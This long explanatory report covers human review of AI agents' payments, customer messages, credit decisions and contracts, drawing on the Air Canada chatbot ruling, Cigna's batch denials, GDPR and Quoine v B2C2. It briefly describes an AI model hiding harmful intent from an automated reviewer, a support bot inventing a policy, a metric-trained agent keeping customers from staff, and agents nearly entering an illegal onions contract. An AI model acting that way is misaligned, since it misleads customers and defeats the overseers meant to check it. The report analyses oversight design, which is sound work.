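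Using another developer's model as the reviewer may help, but it can't supply a rule that nobody wrote down. In Yang's test, nine models judged the actions using the same procedure, and even the lowest miss rate with the original requests was 29%. A human reviewer may know the unwritten rule, but that doesn't help if they approve actions by reflex.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can make mistakes under attack and doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

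Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. Contract changes at the retailer need similar care. If a lawyer catches 60% of the bad changes that the software lets through, the $60 review pays for itself when the software misses more than half of all bad changes. Some published miss rates are above half and others below, and all of them come from coding. Even if the software misses only 17%, the lawyer's review is worthwhile for any contract where a mistake would cost more than about $118,000.

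## Review of customer-facing answers and decisions

An approval gate on the payment system can stop a bad refund, but much of what a customer service agent does never reaches that system. The agent also answers questions, and a customer may buy a ticket or cancel a subscription because of the answer. At the retailer, the output that customers see is of three kinds. Statements tell them something, such as how long they have to return a kettle. Small remedies are mostly refunds. Decisions about a person determine how the retailer treats someone, for instance whether it lets them pay for a washing machine in instalments. The retailer could divide the work like this:

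| Output | What can run alone | What goes to a specialist | How the customer reaches a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Order status, and policy wording that software copies from the approved text | Questions the policy doesn't cover, product safety, legal rights | A button in every conversation, and automatic handover when the agent has no source |
| Small remedy | A refund of up to $500 to the original card within 90 days | A different card, a larger amount, signs of fraud, a dispute about the facts | The same button, repeated in every refusal |
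| Decision about a person | Approval within cautious limits | Refusals, worse terms, closing an account for suspected fraud | A direct contact in the decision letter, and a new reviewer for any appeal |

In the table, refusals in decisions about a person go to staff, while software can approve, because wrongful refusals of credit, like wrongful refusals of refunds, can easily go unnoticed. Automatic approval still needs cautious limits, because credit that a customer can't repay harms the customer too.

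### Statements that cost money

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline didn't consider requests made after travel.

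Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first purchase. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link to the correct page. The airline says it also gave Moffatt a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot. Air Canada also had not explained why customers should check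 one part of its website against another.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The award was C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, or C$812.02 altogether. (Whether a chatbot's message can also form a contract is a separate question.)

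A small claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended the case poorly. It told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms that it never produced. Because the claim was for negligence, a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot and corrected mistakes quickly might do better. But blaming the software is unlikely to work anywhere. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly warned companies in October that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, 2026).

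In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, the code editor company, invented a policy. The editor was logging some users out when they switched devices. When one user asked customer support why, the bot, named "Sam", replied by email that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription" (quoted in eWeek), though the company had no such policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, recounts that users reported cancelling their subscriptions and that co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. Cursor's correction on Reddit came three hours later, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, and by then several users had publicly announced that they were leaving.

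Requiring human approval for payments would not have prevented either mistake, because each bot only sent a message. Having staff read every message before it is sent would be expensive. If the retailer's agent sends 5,000 messages a day and each takes half a minute to read, staff would spend about 42 hours a day reading them, and tired readers would still miss many of the errors.

Software can do much of this review. The retailer could require any message about a price, a deadline, an entitlement or an account rule to cite a clause in the approved policy. The harness would insert the clause's exact wording, and an automated reviewer would check that the rest of the message agreed with it. At Air Canada, the check would have compared "already travelled" with a page that ruled out requests after travel, and that contradiction is easy to spot. At Cursor, the bot would have found no clause to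 cite, so the question would have gone to a person, who might have recognised a bug.

The check works only if the policy is correct, and an agent can still quote a real clause that doesn't apply to the customer's case. Staff should therefore read a sample of what the agent sends. Recording the clause behind each message also makes mistakes easier to repair. If the retailer discovers that a clause was out of date, it can find every customer who received it and offer to honour what the message promised.

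Customers also need to know when they are dealing with software. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act's transparency rules apply from August 2, 2026. They generally require a company to tell people that they are talking to an AI system unless that is obvious. Users who knew that software had written Sam's answer might have waited for confirmation before cancelling, though a label wouldn't have corrected the answer itself.

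### One refund request

Suppose a customer writes to the retailer that her $340 coffee machine has started leaking 20 days after she bought it. She wants a refund, but she has closed the card she paid with. The agent looks up the order and the returns policy, which it may do without approval. It quotes the policy's 90-day refund period for faulty goods and asks for a photograph. She enters her new card number on a secure payment page, so the agent never sees it.

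The agent then proposes refunding $340 for that order to the new card. The harness compares the proposal with the retailer's rules. The amount is below $500 and the order is recent, but the card is not the original one, so the harness holds the proposal for a clerk to review.

Meanwhile, the agent can tell the customer that a member of staff has to approve a refund to a different card and will reply by 5 p.m. the next day. It must not tell her that the money is on its way. The check on outgoing messages can enforce this by blocking any statement that the retailer has paid, or will pay, until the payment system shows an approved refund. Otherwise the clerk could have to honour or break a promise the agent made.

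The clerk's screen shows the order, the original payment, the photograph, the policy clause and any recent changes to the customer's account. The clerk writes down a first opinion before reading the agent's reasons. Most such requests would take a minute or two to review, but someone changed this account's email address two days ago. A fraudster who had taken over the account would make the same request as an honest customer who had changed her bank and her email provider in the same week.

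The clerk can't tell which, so he or she sends the case to a fraud specialist instead of rejecting it. The specialist phones the number that was on the account before the change. If the customer confirms the request, the specialist approves that refund to that card, the harness makes the payment, and the agent tells the customer. If nobody answers, the retailer can offer to send a replacement machine to the address on the original order, which would be little use to a thief elsewhere.

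If the call costs $15 and exposes 80% of frauds, it pays for itself when more than about 5.5% of such requests are fraudulent. That rate is plausible when someone has just changed the account's details, but probably not across all customers with a new card, so the recent change should trigger the call.

If the specialist refuses the refund, the message to the customer should give the reason, state that a person made the decision and explain how to dispute it. A dispute goes to someone who hasn't handled the case. If nobody decides by the deadline, the payment stays on hold and the case moves to a manager. The software shouldn't treat the missed deadline as an approval or a refusal.

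### Getting through to a person

A human representative at Air Canada quoted Moffatt the approximate bereavement fare by telephone on the day of the first booking, and another replied to Moffatt's emails in February. The tribunal's decision doesn't establish whether either was authorized to pay the refund, but the airline accepted that its chatbot had misled a customer and still let the dispute go to a hearing.

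A customer gains little from reaching a person who can't correct the mistake. The retailer could let any clerk honour a wrong statement up to $1,000. Clerks would sometimes pay customers who hadn't been misled, but disputing a $650 claim for 17 hours at $40 an hour costs $680 in staff time, which is more than the claim itself.

Customers also shouldn't have to persuade the agent to transfer them to a person. A button that the harness handles is more reliable than the model's judgement of whether a customer needs the transfer. A model trained on a score that counts conversations resolved without staff may learn to keep customers talking.

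Some conversations should go to a person even if the customer doesn't ask, such as when the customer disputes a fact in the retailer's records, mentions a death or serious illness, or writes a second time about the same fault. Goldman quotes Melanie Warrick, a Cursor customer who stopped using the product after repeatedly getting the same canned reply, probably from an AI system, about an error that never cleared. In the same article, a security executive says that Klarna, a payments company, reversed its plan after complaints about invented answers. It had planned to replace all its human customer service agents.

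Whoever takes over should see the whole conversation, so that the customer doesn't have to start again. If 5% of the 900 customers who get refunds each day ask for a person and each conversation costs $8, the retailer spends $360 a day. Some of these customers will also hope that a person is easier to persuade than the agent. The retailer should have clerks apply the same policy as the agent rather than make the button hard to find.

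### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

Sending every refusal to a specialist doesn't help if the specialist signs it without reviewing it. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe such a system, called PXDX, at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and marked the claim for denial if it didn't match. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

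In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to a later ProPublica story reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation, Cigna's targets in early 2022 allowed four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance, and some of its doctors complained that this was too short to do the job well. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 60 doctors for two months.

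Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that claims with the correct diagnosis codes go through automatically. It also said it was "incorrect" that doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that its reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. But former Cigna doctors confirmed that they had used the system to reject claims quickly, and a former executive said the company used to pay the claims in question. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims the system approved, or how many of the denials were wrong.

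PXDX matched codes against a list and was much simpler than an AI agent, but the economics would be the same for either. Former executives said that properly processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without review. PXDX made denials cheap. Cigna estimated that, for one nerve test, it would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than a proper review would have cost.

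By the retailer's rule for its own reviews, these claims weren't worth a doctor's time. An insurer in that position can pay them, or it can apply a fixed rule and tell patients so. Cigna instead had doctors sign the denials without examining the claims. Patients then received letters in which a doctor appeared to have judged the test unnecessary, which is harder to dispute than a notice that two codes didn't match.

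Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. If wrongly refused patients appealed at that rate and every appeal succeeded, appeals would correct 5% of the mistakes. A right of appeal is worth having, but it can't replace checking refusals that nobody disputes.

One patient, Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although his own doctor had used the test to confirm one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. So that a second review can correct mistakes in the first, the retailer's appeals should go to someone who did not take part in the first decision, can see new evidence from the customer and doesn't answer to the first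 reviewer's manager.

California has since barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must consider the recommendation of the patient's own provider and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

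A doctor who signs batches of denials without opening the files would not meet that standard. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would need records like Cigna's internal spreadsheets to detect a violation. The Act also lets software approve care, which is sensible because the insurer bears the cost of a mistaken approval, while a mistaken denial may leave a patient untreated.

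### When European law requires a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to every industry, unlike California's Act, which covers only health insurers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

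In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely ruled out avoiding Article 22 by having software produce a number and a person announce the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, and it gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods. It kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

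The Court considered whether the score was a decision, whether it came solely from automated processing and whether it affected the person significantly. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. In assessing the effect, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

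The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave people unprotected. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains.

Suppose the retailer buys credit scores from an outside agency to decide who may pay in instalments. If its clerks refuse nearly everyone below a certain score, the score is probably the decision, even though the clerks sign each refusal. The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle cases where a firm's own agent makes recommendations to its staff. But a firm whose staff accept every recommendation would still have trouble arguing that its decisions weren't based solely on automated processing.

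EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* lists Article 22 of the GDPR as still in force in the EU, but the rule could change. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that a proposed amendment would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text under discussion in the Council, where EU governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change.

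The UK has already loosened its version of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. New Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on February 5, 2026, and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, says the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The UK text of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) requires a company that makes significant decisions by software alone to inform people about those decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

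Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) helps to sort ordinary refunds from more serious cases. Under the draft, software that only applies a simple rule set by a person isn't making a decision of its own. The ICO's example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. A decision involves some evaluation of personal information. For the retailer, the likely results are:

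| What the software does | In the EU | In the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a $40 refund because the order is older than 90 days | Probably too minor for Article 22 | Probably not a decision, because a person set the rule |
| Refuses a $40 refund because a model rates the customer as dishonest | A decision, but perhaps too minor | A decision, but perhaps too minor |
| Refuses to let a customer pay in instalments | Needs one of the exceptions, and usually a person on request | Allowed with all the safeguards, including a person on request |

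The refund rows are less certain if consumer law entitles the customer to the money, because refusing it may then affect a legal right. The same decision can also matter much more to some people than to others. The ICO's draft advises companies to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't reliably tell who will be significantly affected. For the retailer, this would mean telling every refused customer how to reach a person, which it should do anyway.

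The guidance isn't final. The ICO consulted on it until May 29, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

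The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Annex III includes credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the retailer's instalment decisions could fall under Article 14, but ordinary refunds are not on the list.

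The amendments also exempt most systems already in use on those dates unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore introduce a system in November 2027 and avoid Article 14 for as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Whether a new language model counts as a significant change will matter because developers now replace their models several times a year. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, regardless of when the system was introduced.

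### What makes human involvement meaningful

UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a company can't avoid the safeguards by having someone sign off on a decision without reviewing it. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also consider the relevant data and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough, and neither is human involvement in designing the system.

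That affects the retailer's "Check" tier, because inspecting a sample of small refunds doesn't count as human involvement in the rest. If the retailer used the same method for instalment refusals, UK law would treat them as automated decisions and require all the safeguards.

Cigna's doctors would have met part of the ICO's test, since they were qualified and, as medical directors, presumably had the authority to approve a claim. But they didn't look at the patient's records, and couldn't have in the 1.2 seconds they spent on each case. A review that short can't be meaningful, though a longer one may also be careless.

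On March 31, 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reported the same weakness in hiring, after working with more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, one of the main findings was that employers often relied solely on these tools, without effective human oversight. Another law firm, Reed Smith, adds that many organisations claimed to have human review, which would put them outside the rules on automated decisions, but the review was often inconsistent or superficial. Applicants therefore faced automated decisions without knowing it.

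Job applicants aren't customers, but the same legal test applies to both. The ICO's findings are more troubling than Cigna's case in one respect, because some of these employers may have believed that their recruiters were making the decisions. The employers weren't a random sample, so the findings don't show how common the problem is. The ICO's May impact assessment for the new guidance (ICO, 2026) also cites evidence of inconsistent practice.

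Human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer knows enough to reach a different answer, examines the evidence in the particular case, and has the time and authority to change the outcome before it affects anyone. If the retailer's software recommends refusing a customer's request to pay in instalments, a credit specialist would read the application and the customer's payment history as well as the score. The specialist could approve the application without a manager's permission, and would record which facts decided the case. If each review takes ten minutes and the software recommends 40 refusals a day, the reviews would take nearly seven hours a day, which is almost a full-time job for one specialist.

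A retailer that can't afford to have staff properly review every instalment application has better options than having them approve the software's decisions with barely a glance. In the UK, it can let the software decide, tell customers so and give anyone who objects a proper review. In the EU, it would first need to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. It could also simplify its terms so that a fixed rule is enough, for example by offering instalments to anyone who has paid for five earlier orders on time. That rule will exclude some customers who would have repaid, but they can see why they were refused and what would change the answer.

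## Review of contracts and other binding commitments

If a retailer's AI agent accepts a supplier's terms by email, the retailer may owe the supplier money for years. A review step that covers only payments won't stop the agent, because no money moves when it accepts. How strictly to review such commitments depends on when they legally bind the retailer and how hard they are to get out of.

### When an agent's act binds the company

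Courts dealt with employees who exceeded their authority long before computers existed. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a company must honour a deal if its own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that whoever made the deal could act for it. For example, if a purchasing manager with an internal limit of $10,000 signs an order for $50,000, a supplier that has dealt with the manager for years and does not know about the limit can usually hold the company to the order.

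An AI system isn't a legal person, so the doctrine doesn't fit it neatly, but legislators have reached much the same result through statutes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, calls a program that acts for someone an "electronic agent". Under section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms, and a program and a person can also form one. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the US law firm Proskauer, adds that the Act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and that clicking "I Agree" may count as a signature. An agent that clicks through a supplier's website could therefore accept terms that nobody at the retailer has read.

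The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Under article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The commission's guide to the law (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own and starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its system's output. The guide leaves the law of agency in place, so apparent authority still matters for the staff who run the system.

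Countries can add article 8, which limits the rule. It prevents the other side from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the agent offered $8,000 for an $8 kettle, the supplier probably couldn't insist on the price, but if it offered $9.50, the retailer would have to pay. These rules have no force until a country enacts them. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer model law meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this UN text and other recent ones.

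An internal limit on the agent may therefore protect the retailer only against suppliers that know about it. Air Canada was similarly held responsible for its chatbot's promise. The retailer should tell its suppliers, preferably in a signed framework agreement, that a contract binds it only when a named officer has signed. According to the UN guide, parties can require human involvement in this way.

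### Quoine v. B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) best shows how hard it can be to undo an automated contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, which come from standing offers that let other customers buy and sell at any time. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to its trading program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.

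By April 19 few orders were left on the exchange. This distorted its estimate of how much two customers owed on ether they had borrowed, so its software treated their collateral as insufficient and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that normally calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether to use when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

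B2C2 sold ether worth about 12 bitcoin for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades on the Quoine exchange, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice gave it no contractual right to do so.

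Quoine also argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. At common law, this defence requires that one side was mistaken about a term of the contract and that the other side actually knew of the mistake. A more flexible version can apply if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. No person on either side knew that the trades were taking place, so the majority considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. The trial judge had found that Boonen set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The defence failed, and Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

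The majority also held that this was the wrong kind of mistake, because the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. For the retailer, this is probably the more important part of the judgment, because many of an agent's errors will be about facts. If an agent misreads a stock count and orders 1,200 kettles instead of 120, its mistake is about the stock, not the terms of the order. The court cited an English case in which a company settled a shipping claim while mistaken about the date a ship had finished unloading. The settlement stood even though the other side had noticed the mistake and kept quiet.

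One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. B2C2 realised something was wrong as soon as it saw the trades the next morning, when Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody else had yet relied on the trades, and they were easy to reverse, so Mance would have let Quoine undo them. That seems the fairer outcome, but businesses can't rely on it because a dissent isn't binding.

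The majority's test covers deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model may give different outputs for the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop as AI systems began to make contracts. It is unclear whether a court would look to the developer that trained the model or to the retailer that wrote its instructions. Courts outside Singapore also don't have to follow the majority's test.

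Even so, the case is a strong warning that review has to come before acceptance, because later correction can't be relied on. The majority noted that the traders could have bargained for a right to review or confirm each contract but chose not to. A retailer that wants such a right has to negotiate it beforehand, for example as a clause that gives either side two working days to cancel anything software agreed to. Suppliers that ship the same day may refuse such a clause or charge for it. Without one, the retailer may have to depend on the supplier's goodwill or on proving what the supplier's staff knew.

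### Who may commit to what

So far the retailer has required a person to approve every contract change. It can reduce that work with a *playbook*, which lists the terms a company accepts clause by clause, usually with a preferred wording, some tolerable alternatives and terms it always refuses. Its lawyers then make most of their decisions once, when they write the playbook. An authority table sets out who may agree to what:

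| Commitment | Who settles the terms | Who can bind the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Stock order up to $3,000 on terms already agreed with the supplier | Agent | Agent |
| Larger stock order on agreed terms | Agent | Buyer |
| Contract worth up to $100,000 with every term inside the playbook | Agent | Head of purchasing |
| Contract worth up to $100,000 with any term outside the playbook | Lawyer, for those terms | Head of purchasing, after the lawyer approves |
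| Contract worth more than $100,000 | Lawyer | Finance director |
| Any other kind of commitment, such as a job offer or a guarantee | Staff, without the agent | A director |

For contracts in the third row, the software accepts the terms automatically and no lawyer reads the contract. A manager still signs it, and should consider whether the retailer wants the deal at all. A contract's value includes its first automatic renewal, because otherwise a supplier could turn a small contract into a large one by adding a renewal clause.

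A person's signature is the final check on a contract only if the agent can't sign and nothing it writes counts as acceptance. The agent should therefore have no access to the signing service. Its messages to suppliers should state that nothing binds the retailer until an authorised person signs, and the harness should hold any message that appears to accept an offer.

### One supplier contract

Suppose the kettle supplier sends a new one-year agreement for about $40,000 of goods. The agent compares each of its 30 clauses with the playbook and finds 27 acceptable as they stand. The supplier wants payment within 15 days where the playbook requires 30, so the agent asks for 30 and the supplier agrees, which leaves two clauses to resolve.

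One clause limits the supplier's liability for any claim to the last three months' payments, about $10,000. The playbook requires a limit of at least 12 months' payments, and no limit if faulty goods injure someone. Recalling a batch of overheating kettles could cost far more than $10,000, so the harness sends the clause to a lawyer. The lawyer reads the clause and notes any objections before opening the agent's suggested rewrite, then asks the supplier for the playbook's terms. The supplier offers a limit of six months' payments, no limit for injuries, and proof of $2 million in product insurance. The six-month limit is still below the playbook's minimum, but the lawyer accepts the offer because the insurance covers recalls, and records the reason.

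The other clause renews the agreement for two years unless the retailer objects at least 90 days before the agreement ends. The playbook allows one-year renewals with 30 days' notice. The longer renewal would also raise the contract's value to $120,000, which would require the finance director's signature. The lawyer persuades the supplier to accept the playbook's terms, which lowers the contract's value to $80,000.

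The head of purchasing then sees the full text, the lawyer's decision on each of the two clauses and the total commitment. Before the contract is signed, software checks that the file matches the version the lawyer approved and sends it back if anything has changed.

The renewal remains a risk after signing because the contract renews automatically if nobody acts, which leaves no agent action for a gate to stop. When the retailer signs, the harness should record the deadline for objecting and, a month before that date, prompt a buyer to decide whether to renew.

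Even a good playbook can have the wrong rule for a particular company. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for recording decisions that people and AI systems make together, includes an invented example in which a junior lawyer working with an AI assistant approves a contract's standard liability limit of 12 months' fees. A partner notices that the client belongs to a group that always gets 24 months, corrects the clause and records that the junior should have escalated it. Software that only compared the clause with the standard terms would have made the same mistake, so a playbook needs rules about the other party as well as the contract's terms.

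### How well AI systems review contracts

AI systems now do well at drafting contracts and answering questions about contract law. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) describes a test in which experienced lawyers and AI tools wrote first drafts. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting* (2025) reports that, in the tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools gave explicit warnings in 83% of their outputs and general tools in 55%, while the lawyers gave none. One risk the lawyers didn't flag was a penalty clause that New York courts might not enforce. They may have been used to raising such points with a client separately, but a buyer who received only their drafts wouldn't have known about the risk. Leodex's *Stanford Study* reports that AI systems beat law professors about 75% of the time in blind comparisons of answers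 to contract law questions.

Reviewing a contract that someone else wrote seems to be harder. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) gave models one clause at a time from the other side's Japanese contract, asked for the risks, the points to negotiate and a better wording, and scored the answers against points from official commentary. Claude Opus 5.5 covered about half of those points, although Opus also did the grading. The paper's own, much smaller model did worst on clauses that someone had tilted against the client, which are the ones a retailer most needs to catch. For longer legal tasks, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, cite an October 2026 evaluation in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter. They work for a company that makes similar tests but did not make this one.

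Direct comparisons of AI with lawyers on contract review often come from companies that sell the software. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* covers an early contest on non-disclosure agreements. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* describes a more recent one, in which three lawyers scored marked-up contracts without knowing who had produced them.

| Source | Task | Lawyers | AI systems |
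|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Futures | Review five NDAs | 85% accuracy on average | 94% |
| Artificial Lawyer | Write a reliable first draft | 56.7% of tasks, 70% for the best lawyer | 73.3% for the best tool |
| BriefGlance | Mark up contracts, scored out of 10 | 4.56 (one lawyer) | 4.52 for Ivo, 3.50 for Claude for Word |
| *XLaw-JP-27B* | List a clause's risks and improve it | Not tested | 48% of points for Claude Opus 5.5 |
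| Zhang and colleagues | Complete a long legal task | Not tested | About 25% for the best model |

The lawyer in BriefGlance's contest spent about ten hours on 19 reviews and scored less than half the available marks. A retailer choosing between a lawyer and an AI system shouldn't assume that either will find everything.

The type of error matters as much as the score. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), which tests how accurately models extract facts from contracts, counts an answer as wrong if it omits a condition, adds one that isn't there, or changes an amount or a date. In the kettle contract, a summary might read "liability limited to six months' payments" and leave out the exception for injuries. Because the summary looks complete, only someone who opens the clause would notice the omission. An invented condition may lead the retailer to rely on a right to cancel that it doesn't have.

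### Turning a playbook into rules

Checking whether a contract follows a company's playbook is a narrower task than finding every risk in the contract. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested the narrower task by comparing five NDAs with 95 guidelines from a real company's playbook. The company's legal team verified the 475 correct answers. GPT-4.1, an older model, was right 75.8% of the time when it read the guideline and the contract and gave a verdict. A program that approved everything would have been right 86.5% of the time. The model caught some real violations but raised many false alarms.

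Malik and colleagues then had a model turn each guideline into an explicit rule. For example, the company might require anyone who shares a secret orally to confirm it in writing within ten days. At review time, the model answers small questions about the text, such as whether the contract sets a deadline and whether it is ten days or less. Ordinary software then applies the rule to the answers. With the same model, accuracy rose to 93.4%. The system was also more consistent. It was right in all ten repeated runs on 92.1% of the decisions, compared with 69.1% for a model that read the raw guidelines.

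Newer models need less help from explicit rules. On a smaller set of guidelines, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 85.0% of the time with the raw text, only about two percentage points below the rule system running on an older Claude model. Explicit rules still have the advantage that a lawyer can read them and correct one without changing the others. But 93.4% accuracy means about six wrong decisions for every contract checked against 95 guidelines. Missed violations are the more serious errors because the contract goes on to be signed, whereas a false alarm only wastes some of a lawyer's time.

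### The onion contract

Some commitments are dangerous even though the amount is small and each term looks reasonable. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices, with another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. An engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions in January. If the market price was above $0.65 by then, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop.

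Both agents were ready to go ahead when another employee told them that a US law from 1958, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Seymour Cash then cancelled the plan. Anthropic doesn't describe this employee as an assigned reviewer, so catching the problem may have depended on someone with unusual knowledge happening to read the conversation.

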